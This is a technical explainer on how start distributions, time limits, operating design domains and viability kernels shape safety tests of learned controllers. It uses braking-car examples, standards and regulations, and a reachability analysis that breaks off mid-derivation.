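# Choosing start states and operating regions for safety tests of learned controllers

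## Why the start of a test decides its result

A learned controller turns observations into actions using a rule that comes from training rather than from equations an engineer wrote by hand. Machine-learning researchers call this rule a policy. It is usually a neural network, and it can drive a car, balance a walking robot or move a robot arm. Nobody can tell from a large network's weights whether it will crash the car. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) notes that formal proofs work for small networks but generally not for networks with millions or billions of parameters. Engineers therefore run tests in which they put the system in some state, let the controller act and record whether it fails. After many trials, they use the share that ended in failure as the controller's failure rate.

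That rate depends on the starting states as well as the controller. Changing only the starting states can move it from zero to more than 90%.

### What a test consists of

The state of a system is everything about it and its surroundings that, together with the controller's actions, determines what happens next. Sensors give the controller an observation of the state, which is often noisy or incomplete. The controller uses the observation to choose an action, the system moves to a new state, and the loop repeats. For a car, the state includes its speed and the positions of other vehicles, the observation may be a camera image, and the action is a command to the brakes and steering.

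Conditions that stay fixed during a trial, such as road friction, are also part of the state. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) treats uncertain parameters of this kind as extra state variables whose rate of change is zero. A trial on an icy road therefore starts from a different state than one on a dry road.

A run is one trial, from a start state to a failure or the time limit. To define a run, the tester must choose a start distribution (the probability distribution that supplies the start states), a failure set (the states that the system must never enter) and a time limit. The failure set can be simple. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) counted any collision with a wall as a failure for a simulated car, and any state with its head below a fixed height as a failure for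 a simulated humanoid.

Defining failure as something that must never happen is practical because one recorded run can show that it happened. Corso and colleagues separate safety properties (a bad event will not occur) from liveness properties (a good event will eventually occur). A single recorded run into the wall refutes the claim that a car never hits walls, but no recorded run can refute the claim that the car will eventually arrive, because it might still arrive later. Adding a deadline makes the second claim refutable too, as in their example of a vehicle that must come within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds.

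Write p₀(s) for the start distribution and F(s, T) for the probability that a run from state s enters the failure set within T seconds. The failure rate is then an average over starts:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int F(s,T)\,p_0(s)\,ds$$

Uesato and colleagues use essentially this definition. The controller enters the formula only through F, and the tester chooses p₀ and T. One of their humanoid controllers fell about once in 110,000 runs, but every run began from a standing pose drawn from one fixed distribution, so we can't infer from this rate how often the controller would fall after a hard shove.

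### A car that brakes too gently

A small example shows how much depends on p₀. A car approaches a stationary obstacle at a speed v between 0 and 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a gap d between 0 and 100 m. The state is the pair (v, d), so the possible start states fill a rectangle. The brakes can slow the car at 8 m/s², but the learned controller, which brakes from the first instant, achieves only 6 m/s². A car that slows at a constant rate a travels v²/(2a) before it stops, so this one needs a gap of v²/12, which is 75 m from 30 m/s and 18.75 m from 15 m/s. If the gap is smaller, the car hits the obstacle.

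Suppose one tester draws starts uniformly from the whole rectangle. Only the start is random, so the collision rate is the share of the rectangle in which d is less than v²/12. The area under that curve is 30³/36 = 750 and the rectangle's area is 30 × 100 = 3,000, so the rate is 25%.

Another tester has town driving in mind and starts every run below 15 m/s with a gap above 20 m. The car never needs more than 18.75 m to stop, so it never collides, however many runs the tester does. A tester who instead picks speeds of 20 to 30 m/s and gaps under 50 m will see collisions in about 92% of runs. All the testers use the same controller, and none has made a mistake. More runs wouldn't make their results agree, because they would only reduce the statistical error around a collision rate that each tester's start distribution has already fixed.

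Dietrich and colleagues used a similar problem as a benchmark, in which a car has to brake behind a leading vehicle. They computed a set of supposedly safe starts by optimistically assuming that the car brakes at 8 m/s², then simulated a car that could brake at only 3 m/s². They sampled starts uniformly from the set, ran each simulation for 10 s, and counted a gap of zero as a collision. The collision rate was 0.845%. The failures lay in a thin region near the set's boundary, so a different set of starts would have given the same car a different rate.

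Failures cluster in physical systems too. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied robot arms on precise manipulation tasks, where the start state depends mainly on how an operator lays out the objects. One policy succeeded 86% of the time overall, but 95% of its failures came from 25% of the start states. If all starts are equally likely, the policy failed about 53% of the time in that quarter and about 1% of the time elsewhere. A tester who used only layouts from the easier region would conclude that the robot almost never fails.

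### How long a run lasts

The time limit can also hide a failure. If the braking car starts at 30 m/s with a gap of 60 m, it will collide because it needs 75 m to stop. After t seconds the remaining gap is 60 − 30t + 3t² metres, which reaches zero at t = 5 − √5, or about 2.8 s, with the car still moving at 13 m/s. A tester who stops every run after 2 s finds the car 12 m short of the obstacle and records a pass. But the car is still moving at 18 m/s, and the collision is unavoidable because even full braking at 8 m/s² would take just over 20 m to stop it.

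Here are the collision rates for the same car, under a short and a sufficient time limit:

| Range of starts (uniform draw) | 2 s limit | 5 s limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 m/s, gap 0 to 100 m | 19.6% | 25% |
| Below 15 m/s, gap above 20 m | 0% | 0% |
| 20 to 30 m/s, gap below 50 m | 76% | 92% |

Five seconds is enough because a car that slows from 30 m/s at 6 m/s² is stationary by then, and nothing further can happen to it. Many systems have no such natural end. A walking robot has to keep walking, and something may always trip it. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that a system under random disturbances of unbounded size leaves its safe set in finite time with probability 1, whatever the controller does. For such systems, a safety claim is useful only if it covers a stated period. For example, if a robot has a constant 0.01% chance of falling at each control step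 and takes ten steps a second, it falls within a minute about 6% of the time and within an hour about 97% of the time.

Testers often want to know whether a system stays safe after the run ends. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) treats this requirement as intractable to verify directly and replaces it with a check over a finite horizon. The check relies on a backup controller and a set of states that the system can stay within indefinitely under suitable control. For the braking car, a standstill short of the obstacle is such a state. If the tester requires a standstill as well as no collision, the 2-second run from 30 m/s counts as unfinished instead of as a pass.

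*Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a test of a fallback controller on 4,000 maps with obstacles and a time limit of 8 s. The system failed twice, both times because it had not reached its safe set when time ran out. It never collided, so a test that counted only collisions would have recorded no failures. The start states were sampled uniformly from those that the method's own learned safety estimate had marked as safe. That is a fair way to check the estimate, but the result doesn't carry over to starts outside that set.

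### What training runs leave out

A hand-written braking rule applies the same equation at 10 m/s and at 30 m/s. A trained network is not guaranteed to be that consistent, because its behaviour depends on its training data. In reinforcement learning, the method behind many learned controllers, the controller produces this data itself by acting, collecting a numerical reward and adjusting itself to collect more. *Exploring Restart Distributions* (2018) explains that a network has far fewer parameters than there are states, so an adjustment for one state changes its behaviour in many others, and that training weights each state by how often the runs visit it. Those visits depend on the policy and the start distribution. If no run visits a state, that state has no weight, and the network's behaviour there is a by-product of what it learned elsewhere.

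Suppose the braking car had trained only on runs that began below 15 m/s with gaps above 20 m. Braking never raises the speed, so the data would contain nothing from the upper half of the speed range. In the lower half, the gap at speed v would always be more than v²/12 plus 1.25 m. The runs would cover about 46% of the rectangle, and the car can still stop in time from every state in that part. Training would never have produced a crash, so nothing in it would have pushed the controller to brake harder. A tester who reused the training starts wouldn't find a crash either. If anything, the example understates the risk, because it assumes that the controller brakes equally hard at every speed. A real network that had never been trained at 25 m/s might not brake at all at that speed.

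*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of state. On-policy states are those the trained controller meets with more than negligible probability from its usual starts. Off-policy states are ones that some other policy could reach from those starts. Unreachable states are valid, but no policy can reach them from those starts. For the car, 25 m/s is off-policy if it has an accelerator and unreachable if it can only brake, although that is an ordinary speed on a road. A test that uses the training environment and the training starts covers only on-policy states. Witty and colleagues call success on such a test the weakest kind of generalization. In a video game, they cut a trained agent's reward roughly tenfold with one small change to its start.

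Designers train from narrow starts mostly because it is easier. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, observe that many standard simulated walkers begin each run in almost the same pose. They found that broader starts usually slowed learning and lowered the final reward, but produced more robust controllers. Ankile and colleagues report a reinforcement-learning method that reached 84% success on a simulated task with narrow starts and 0% on the version with broad ones. Collecting data in short bursts can further narrow the range of states seen in training. In a simulated cube-stacking task, *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the early bursts of 25 steps clustered around the reset states, while bursts of 100 steps gave broad coverage.

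Theory also gives a reason to use a wide range of start states. *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) summarises a 2002 result by Kakade and Langford. Let ρ*(s) be how often an optimal controller visits state s, and μ(s) how often training begins there. The trained controller's shortfall against the optimal one has an upper bound proportional to the largest value of ρ*(s)/μ(s) over all states. If training never begins in some state that an optimal controller would visit, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The controller may still perform well from such states, but the tester has to check that it does.

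### Three questions for the tester

In three runs, the braking car again starts at 30 m/s and only the gap changes. It stops from 80 m but collides from 60 m and 50 m. Full braking would have stopped it in 56.25 m, so the collision from 60 m was avoidable, but no controller could have prevented the one from 50 m. A collision count alone doesn't distinguish between the two, although only the collision from 60 m is evidence of a fault in the controller. If the car is a town shuttle that never exceeds 15 m/s, none of the three runs is relevant to its safety.

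Before choosing start states or trusting someone else's failure rate, a tester has to ask three questions. The first is where the designers intend the controller to work, which is a decision about roads, speeds and weather that simulation cannot settle. The second is where safety is possible, meaning from which states some sequence of allowed actions avoids failure forever. Control theorists call this set of states the viability kernel, and it depends on the brakes and the road but not on the controller. The third, which most people assume a test answers by itself, is where this particular controller achieves safety. For the braking car, simple algebra shows that this is every start with a gap of more than v²/12. There is no such derivation for a neural network that drives from camera images, so the tester has to infer the answer from runs.

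## Describing the region in which the controller is to work

Designers usually begin by describing in a sentence where the controller should work. For example, the braking car might become a shuttle that carries passengers around a town centre at up to 15 m/s, on dry or wet roads, but not in snow or thick fog. A simulator can't draw start states from that sentence, so the tester has to turn it into an operating region, the set of states and conditions in which the designers want the controller to work. The description has to be precise enough for two people to agree on whether a given start state lies inside the region.

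### From an intended use to a set of states

The tester first lists the conditions that affect what the controller observes or what its actions do to the vehicle. For a road vehicle, these usually include the type of road, the area, the speed range, the weather, the time of day and the other traffic, as well as the vehicle's load and tyre wear. A condition left off the list still has some value in every run. If nobody lists friction, for example, every run takes place on the simulator's default road surface, which is probably dry, and the result is a failure rate for dry roads.

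Each condition then needs a unit and a range. The tester replaces "wet" with the friction coefficient μ, the ratio of the largest force the tyres can exert along the road to the weight they carry. With gravity rounded to 10 m/s², the tyres can slow the car at up to 10μ m/s², so μ = 0.8 gives the 8 m/s² of the earlier example. Visibility becomes the distance w at which the camera first detects an obstacle. The car keeps its speed until then and then brakes.

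| Condition | Range for the shuttle | Interior value | Edge value | Just outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed v | 0 to 15 m/s | 8 m/s | 15 m/s | 17 m/s |
| Gap d at the start | 20 to 100 m | 60 m | 20 m | 15 m |
| Friction μ | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Visibility w | 30 m or more | 100 m | 30 m | 20 m |

Every range needs a reason that someone else can check. The speed limit is easy to justify because a limiter on the vehicle can enforce it. The 20 m gap is much harder to justify because pedestrians may step out, or other drivers pull out, closer than that.

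Friction, visibility, load and steady wind barely change during a short run, but the tester doesn't know in advance which values the shuttle will meet. Dietrich and colleagues' device of treating such quantities as extra state variables works well here. Once the obstacle is visible, the shuttle moves according to

$$\dot v = -\min(6,\,10\mu), \qquad \dot d = -v, \qquad \dot\mu = 0, \qquad \dot w = 0$$

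until it stops or hits something. The minimum appears because the learned controller never brakes harder than 6 m/s² and a slippery road may not allow even that. The car stops in time if v²/(2 min(6, 10μ)) is less than the smaller of d and w. A start is now a point in four dimensions, and the start distribution has to specify how often the road is slippery and whether slippery roads tend to coincide with poor visibility.

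This treatment fails when the quantity changes within a run. If the shuttle drives from dry asphalt onto a patch of ice, μ changes, and the tester has to either add the position of the ice to the state or treat friction as a disturbance that acts during the run. Gusts raise the same problem, although a steady wind does not.

Four ranges make a four-dimensional box, but some combinations inside it may never occur. Some are physically impossible, such as settled snow on a hot afternoon. The operator can rule out others, for instance by limiting the shuttle to 10 m/s whenever μ is below 0.6. Such a limit justifies an exclusion only if it can be enforced. A shuttle that can't measure friction will sometimes drive at 15 m/s on a wet road, so those starts have to stay in the region. Nobody remembering a combination is a poor reason to leave it out. The tester should record the reason for each exclusion,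 because a change of operator or a new friction sensor can undo one exclusion without affecting the rest.

Finally, the tester marks each start as in the interior of the region, at its edge or just outside it. Interior starts represent ordinary service. Edge starts matter because conditions there are usually hardest, although a camera may work at noon and at midnight but fail at dusk, in the middle of the range for light. Starts just outside matter because the shuttle will sometimes leave its region without detecting it, for example when it estimates friction at 0.4 and the true value is 0.35.

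The edge of the operating region need not match the boundary between safe and unsafe starts. The shuttle still stops in time when any one of the four conditions takes its value from the last column of the table and the other three keep their interior values, but some starts inside the region end in a collision.

### What an operational design domain leaves open

Engineers and regulators call the written description of such conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the European Union, defines it as the operating conditions for which a system is specifically designed. These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. An ODD therefore records where the designers intended the system to work, so a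 multi-storey car park can belong to a parking system's ODD even if the system regularly hits pillars there.

An ODD is also much coarser than a set of states. The shuttle's might be "town roads, daylight, dry or wet, up to 15 m/s". A shuttle moving at 15 m/s fits this description whether the street is empty or a pedestrian is 2 m ahead. The ODD doesn't specify the distance to the pedestrian, although whether the shuttle crashes depends on it. Two teams could therefore start every test inside the same ODD and report very different failure rates.

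A scenario adds what happens over time. The Commission defines it as a sequence or combination of situations that testers use to assess safety requirements, for example "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and stops in the lane". An ODD may include pedestrians, but it doesn't specify what they do. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), by WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, proposes correcting a sentence in draft United Nations guidance because an ODD contains no definition of traffic behaviour. The tester still has to choose a start state for each run of a scenario. The shuttle may stop if the pedestrian is 25 m ahead and may fail to stop if the pedestrian is 10 m ahead, but both runs belong to the same scenario.

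The EU regulation distinguishes nominal, critical and failure scenarios. Nominal scenarios are foreseeable and non-critical. Critical scenarios include very unlikely events and conditions that expose the system's weaknesses, such as heavy rain or low sun shining into the cameras. In failure scenarios, a component of the vehicle or its driving system breaks. The shuttle's table covers no such failures, so a tester would have to add a condition, such as the state of the brakes, to test one.

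### What standards and regulators require

Official documents mostly govern how a manufacturer describes an ODD and argues from it. They leave most of the choice of start states to the manufacturer.

ISO 34503 is the standard for describing an operational design domain (ODD). It sets requirements for a hierarchical taxonomy of operating conditions and for the format in which a manufacturer uses that taxonomy to define an ODD (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2023). The first edition, published in August 2023, is still current. It excludes test procedures for the ODD's attributes and requirements for monitoring them, so a manufacturer can fully comply with the standard without having a test.

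ISO 21448, published in 2022, applies more directly to testing. It covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when low sun blinds a camera. That suits learned controllers, because a network can produce a wrong output for an unfamiliar image without any component having failed. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. The manufacturer has to shrink the set of hazardous scenarios, including those it hasn't yet discovered. A grid of known conditions can't cover those undiscovered scenarios by itself.

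In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules come in two texts. The first, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) circulated it as a draft on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, so as of October 2026 it is not yet in force. The second is a Global Technical Regulation, which doesn't bind manufacturers directly. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety agency, each signatory is expected to begin bringing some or all of it into national law, or to give written notice of why it can't.

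Under the global regulation, a manufacturer must present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The manufacturer has no single performance figure to meet, so much of the argument depends on the choice of tests. The first versions of the two texts contain no taxonomy for describing an operational design domain (ODD). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists this among the gaps that the UN working group still has to address.

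The guidance that accompanies the rules was also still changing in 2026. WMG proposed that the guidance's sentence on dependencies in an ODD should cover the values of attributes as well as the attributes themselves. Dependencies between values help a tester work out which combinations can occur. For example, knowing that temperatures well above freezing exclude ice is more useful than knowing only that temperature and road surface are related.

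Aviation regulators distinguish the operational domain of a whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of the machine-learning component inside it, two levels that the road rules tend to merge. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects evidence that an AI-based system works safely within its declared operational domain. For a landing aid, that domain might include approaches in light rain, and the component's ODD would then have to cover the contrast and blur that rain produces in the camera image. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's framework for its limited guidance on getting from the system's domain to the component's ODD, and identifies defining that ODD as a key remaining challenge. EASA's rules are also unfinished. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial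 intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes a generic proposal from November 2025, with a second planned for 2026 to apply it to particular branches of aviation.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026), an amendment on automated parking that is already in force, gives the most concrete start states. It caps the speed at 30 km/h and lists basic scenarios, from which the manufacturer selects those that fit the operational design domain (ODD). The approval authority can require more scenarios and sets the criteria for passing. In one scenario, the tester places a small object in the car's path at whichever of eight kinds of location apply, including behind a curve, in the middle of a parking space and within the first metre after a downward ramp has reached its constant slope. A sensor's view is likely to be worst at several of these places, so the list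 serves as a set of edge starts.

The amendment also allows a car that only appears to have left the ODD, for example because of a brief positioning error, to continue its trip once the system has confirmed that it is still inside.

The amendment defines the test object as representing the smallest vulnerable road user that the system "is able to detect and react to", and the manufacturer specifies the object's size. Read literally, this definition weakens the test, because a system with poorer sensors can be tested with a larger object. The main protection against this is the authority's power to set the pass criteria and add conditions.

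### Too many combinations to test

Eight conditions with four levels each, such as four speeds and four kinds of weather, give 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. At one minute per run, running each combination once takes more than six weeks, and a ninth four-level condition would raise that to about six months. One run per combination may not be enough if the outcome also depends on chance.

Software testers have long used pairwise coverage to reduce such numbers. They choose tests so that, for any two conditions, every pair of levels occurs together in at least one test. Eight conditions with four levels each form 28 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, which makes 448 combinations in all. Each run covers 28 of them. At least 16 runs are needed, because any two conditions alone have 16 combinations, and a standard design called an orthogonal array covers all 448 in 32 runs. This reduces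 65,536 runs to 32, but it assumes that any failure needs at most two conditions to coincide.

For the shuttle that assumption is false. Give each of its four conditions two levels, the interior value and the edge value from the table above, and there are 16 combinations. Runs A to E cover every pair of levels:

| Run | Speed | Gap | Friction | Visibility | Needed to stop | Available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
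| A | 15 m/s | 20 m | 0.6 | 100 m | 18.8 m | 20 m | Stops |
| B | 15 m/s | 60 m | 0.4 | 30 m | 28.1 m | 30 m | Stops |
| C | 8 m/s | 20 m | 0.4 | 30 m | 8.0 m | 20 m | Stops |
| D | 8 m/s | 60 m | 0.6 | 30 m | 5.3 m | 30 m | Stops |
| E | 8 m/s | 60 m | 0.4 | 100 m | 8.0 m | 60 m | Stops |
| F | 15 m/s | 20 m | 0.4 | 100 m | 28.1 m | 20 m | Collides |

A tester who stops after run E has complete pairwise coverage and no failures. Run F lies inside the operating region too, and the shuttle hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s. The collision needs high speed, a short gap and a slippery road together, and none of the first five runs combines all three. (Whether any controller could have prevented it is a separate question.)

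Random sampling would also work poorly here, because only about one start in 1,060 leads to a collision if the tester draws speed, gap and friction uniformly and independently from their ranges. Visibility makes no difference within this region, because the car always needs less than 30 m to stop.

Covering every combination of three conditions would take eight runs for the shuttle and would include the one that fails. The number of runs rises quickly with more levels. Eight conditions with four levels each need at least 64 runs for three-way coverage, and the 32-run pairwise design covers at most half of the 3,584 three-way combinations. These designs also don't test values between their levels. In run A, the shuttle stops with little more than a metre to spare at μ = 0.6. It would need 22.5 m to stop at μ = 0.5 and would collide, but 0.5 is not one of the levels.

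The program that generates the list has to exclude impossible combinations, such as ice at 25 °C. If the tester instead deletes a run containing one afterwards, the run's other pairs are lost too. With eight conditions there are 27 of these, and some may occur in no other run. Even a complete list doesn't give a failure rate, because it includes similar numbers of runs for common and very rare combinations.

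### Experts, recorded trips and test results

So far an expert has defined the shuttle's region. Experts can include conditions that nobody has recorded, such as a flood in a street that has never flooded, and they can give reasons for every limit. But they divide the world into categories that make sense to people. An engineer lists rain and fog, while a neural network that processes camera images may react to the pattern of wet leaves on the road or to a reflection in a shop window. If no category covers such a detail, testers will not deliberately vary it when they choose start states.

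Recorded trips correct some of this, because their ranges and correlations come from real streets. But a log can easily miss rare combinations. If two independent conditions each occur on 1% of trips, they occur together on one trip in 10,000, and a log of 1,000 trips has about a 90% chance of containing no examples.

A region fitted to logged data also depends on who was driving. People slow down in fog, so a log of human driving may contain no car at 15 m/s with 30 m of visibility. A learned controller that doesn't slow down will reach those states, but a region fitted to the human log would exclude them.

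A third approach infers the region from test results. In *AutoODD* (2025), Martin, Patrikar and Scherer use a large language model to direct the search. The model receives a list of categories with possible keywords for each and picks one keyword per category, which yields a description such as an overcast winter afternoon over low mountains. A converter turns the description into an input for the system under test, which passes or fails. Each result updates a set of Gaussian processes, statistical models that estimate the chance of failure at untried inputs and the uncertainty of that estimate. The language model mostly chooses the next test by its own reasoning, but in a set share of steps the algorithm overrides it and uses the statistical models instead. At the end, the language model summarises the failures using the same keywords.

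Martin and colleagues first tried this on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits in ten colours. They removed every 7, every cyan digit, or ten random pairs of digit and colour from the training data, then checked how quickly the search found the resulting failures. It did much better when a whole digit or colour was missing than when the gaps were scattered. This is a limitation for safety testing, where an isolated pocket of failures may be the dangerous one. Without the override, the search finished sooner but was no longer guaranteed to cover the whole space. The space is also small enough to test all 100 combinations of digit and colour, so the experiment tests the order in which the method finds failures more than how well it works in a large one.

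Their second experiment used AirTrack, a system that detects other aircraft in camera images. Five categories (time of day, cloud, background, season and weather) gave 1,440 combinations. An image generator produced the scenes, which the team animated with recorded aircraft tracks. Overrides guided by the statistical models found failures faster than random overrides did, and found many more failures than a search without overrides. This time, though, there were no planted failures to check the list against. A failure may also come from something odd in a generated image rather than a weakness that would appear in flight. Of the 1,440 combinations, 216 (15%) pair a clear sky with heavy rain, snow or a thunderstorm, so a search that treats all combinations as possible can run tests in weather that doesn't happen.

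AutoODD still relies on experts for its categories, and Martin and colleagues leave removing that dependence to future work. A larger difficulty is that they define an ODD as the conditions under which a model can be expected to perform reliably, whereas regulators define it as the conditions for which the system was designed. Their method therefore maps where the controller succeeds. A tester who adopts that map as the operating region and then tests inside it has largely ensured that the controller will pass. This is the most direct form of shrinking a region after seeing the results.

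The three approaches are more useful when used to check one another. If the shuttle's logs show pedestrians stepping out 12 m ahead, the experts' lower limit of 20 m is wrong, even if every test below 20 m ends in a crash.

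## Finding the starts from which any controller could stay safe

When the shuttle hit the obstacle on a slippery road, the learned controller was already braking as hard as the tyres allowed, so no controller that only brakes could have prevented the collision. The collision is therefore no reason to retrain the network. To avoid needless retraining, the tester has to find the starts from which some controller could have stayed safe.

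### The viability kernel

The viability kernel comes from the work of the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, who began developing viability theory in 1976 and set it out in *Viability Theory* (1991). He studied systems that have to stay within limits forever, including populations, economies and machines.

Robotics researchers use the same idea. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, call a state viable if some policy can keep the system out of the failure set at all times with probability 1. If C is the failure set and s_t is the state at step t, the kernel is

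$$K = \{\,s_0 : \text{some policy gives } P(s_t \notin C) = 1 \text{ for every } t \ge 0\,\}$$

If a system starts outside the kernel K, no controller can keep it safe indefinitely, even if it has not yet violated a safety limit. The kernel depends on which actions the tester allows. A car that can swerve as well as brake has a larger kernel than one that can only brake.

Disturbances, such as gusts or the actions of other drivers, are usually modeled as an adversary's moves in a game against the controller. The controller picks an action, the adversary picks the most harmful disturbance within stated limits, and a state belongs to the kernel only if the controller can stay safe whatever the adversary picks. Suppose patches of ice can cut the braking car's best deceleration from 8 to 6 m/s² at any moment. In the worst case the ice is always there, so the car needs as much room as it would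 with a best deceleration of 6 m/s². If the adversary can switch the brakes off, no moving car is safe at any distance. The kernel's size depends heavily on the disturbance limits, so the tester has to justify them, just like the ranges of the operating region.

Some models assume unbounded noise, under which no state is safe forever. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a state as viable if some policy avoids failure for T steps with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The designer chooses T and δ.

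Control engineers use two related terms. A controlled invariant set is a set of states in which every state has an action that keeps the system inside the set. A car parked short of the obstacle is an example with only one state. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove under mild technical conditions that the viability kernel is the largest controlled invariant set outside the failure set. (Staying out of the failure set demands less than settling at an intended equilibrium, which defines the region of attraction.)

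A backward reachable set contains the states from which a system can end up in some target. If the target is the failure set, the term can mean either the states from which every choice of actions leads to failure, which are exactly the states outside the kernel, or the states from which some choice does. The second set is much larger, because a driver can hit an obstacle from almost anywhere by not braking. Anyone who uses a published set needs to check which kind it is.

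### Removing doomed states from a grid

If a system has finitely many states, a short procedure finds the kernel:

1. Start with every state outside the failure set.
2. Remove each state that has no action leading to a remaining state.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass removes nothing.

Wang and Zhang write one pass as K_{k+1} = K_k ∩ Pre(K_k), where Pre(K_k) is the set of states from which some action leads into K_k.

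Suppose, for example, that a car is on a road divided into cells. In each step it can lower its speed by at most 1, and it then moves forward by as many cells as its new speed. The gap is the number of empty cells in front of the car, and the car crashes if it has to move further than the gap.

At speed 3, the car can slow to 2 and must then move two cells. With a gap of 0 or 1 it crashes immediately, so the first pass removes both states. With a gap of 2 it reaches speed 2 with gap 0 without crashing, so the first pass keeps this state. But the first pass removes speed 2 with gap 0, because from there the car must move at least one cell and crash. The second pass then removes speed 3 with gap 2, because every move from it leads to a crash or a removed state. From speed 3 with gap 3, the car can reach speed 2 with gap 1, then speed 1 with gap 0, and then stop. All these states remain, so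 speed 3 with gap 3 stays in the kernel. The third pass removes nothing.

| Speed | Gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| 1 | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| 2 | removed in pass 1 | stays | stays | stays |
| 3 | removed in pass 1 | removed in pass 1 | removed in pass 2 | stays |

A start removed on pass k is certain to lead to failure within k steps. If the grid also included speed 4, the car would need a gap of 6 at that speed. A gap of 5 would be removed only on the third pass, so a test limited to two steps would miss that failure.

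When there are disturbances, the procedure keeps a state only if some action leads to a remaining state whatever the disturbance. Suppose the wheels can slip once per run, so that one attempt to brake has no effect. The state must then also record whether the slip has happened. At speed 3 the car needs a gap of 6 instead of 3, because the worst slip comes in the first step, when the car moves three cells without slowing.

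For a continuous system, the grid gives only an approximation because the next state usually falls between grid points. If the program rounds it to a safer point, some doomed states stay in the set. If it rounds to a more dangerous point, it wrongly removes some viable states.

### Which of the braking car's collisions were avoidable

The kernel for the braking car, which approaches an obstacle at speed v with a gap d, can be found without a grid. Under full braking at 8 m/s², the car stops in a distance of v²/16. If it brakes later or less hard, it is travelling faster at every point along the road, so no other way of braking stops it in a shorter distance. The kernel is therefore the set of starts with d ≥ v²/16.

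The tester who drew starts uniformly, with speeds up to 30 m/s and gaps up to 100 m, saw collisions in 25% of runs. No controller could have prevented a collision from the starts under the curve v²/16, which cover an area of 30³/48 = 562.5 out of 3,000, or 18.75%. The remaining 6.25 percentage points of collisions were avoidable. Since 81.25% of starts are viable, the controller crashed from 6.25/81.25 = 7.7% of those starts.

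The same calculation for the other two testers gives very different results:

| Range of starts (uniform draw) | All collisions | Unavoidable | Avoidable | Avoidable, as a share of viable starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 m/s, gap 0 to 100 m | 25% | 18.75% | 6.25% | 7.7% |
| Below 15 m/s, gap above 20 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 to 30 m/s, gap below 50 m | 92% | 78% | 14% | 65% |

So the failure rate still depends on the start distribution even after the tester removes every doomed start. In the last row, most viable starts lie near the edge of the kernel, where a controller that brakes too gently fails.

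The kernel also helps to find when a controller made its mistake. Massiani and colleagues call an action viable if it leads from a viable state to another viable state. In a system without randomness, every avoidable failure includes an action that isn't viable. When the car starts at 30 m/s with a gap of 60 m, it hits the obstacle after about 2.8 s, but it leaves the kernel after 0.53 s. From then on even full braking can't prevent the collision, so an engineer looking for the error should examine the first half second.

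For cars, a quick version of this check is the brake threat number, which rates how hard it is to avoid a collision by braking. Above 1, braking can't prevent the collision. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) use a limit of 0.8 as one of their pass criteria and allow for the time brakes take to build up force. Without that delay, the number for the braking car is v²/(16d). At 30 m/s, it is 0.94 with a gap of 60 m and 1.125 with a gap of 50 m.

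### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability gives each state s a number V(s) instead of only labelling it viable or doomed. Let l(s) be the signed distance from s to the failure set, negative inside the set. V(s) is the largest value that any controller can achieve for the minimum of l over a run starting at s. The viability kernel is the set of states with V(s) ≥ 0.

For a system that moves in steps and has no disturbances, V satisfies

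$$V(s) = \min\{\,l(s),\ \max_a V(s')\,\}$$

where s′ is the state that follows when the controller takes action a in state s. In continuous time this becomes a partial differential equation:

$$0 = \min\Big\{\,l(s) - V(s,t),\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_a \min_w \nabla V \cdot f(s,a,w)\Big\}$$

Here f is the state's rate of change and w is the disturbance. The controller maximizes and the adversary minimizes. A computer sets V equal to l at the end of the horizon and works backwards in time until V stops changing.

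For the braking car without disturbances, l is the gap d, and the solution is V = d − v²/16. To check this, let a be the deceleration. The speed then changes at a rate of −a and the gap at −v, so

$$\nabla V \cdot f = \Big(-\frac{v}{8}\Big)(-a) - v = v\Big(\frac{a}{8} - 1\Big)$$

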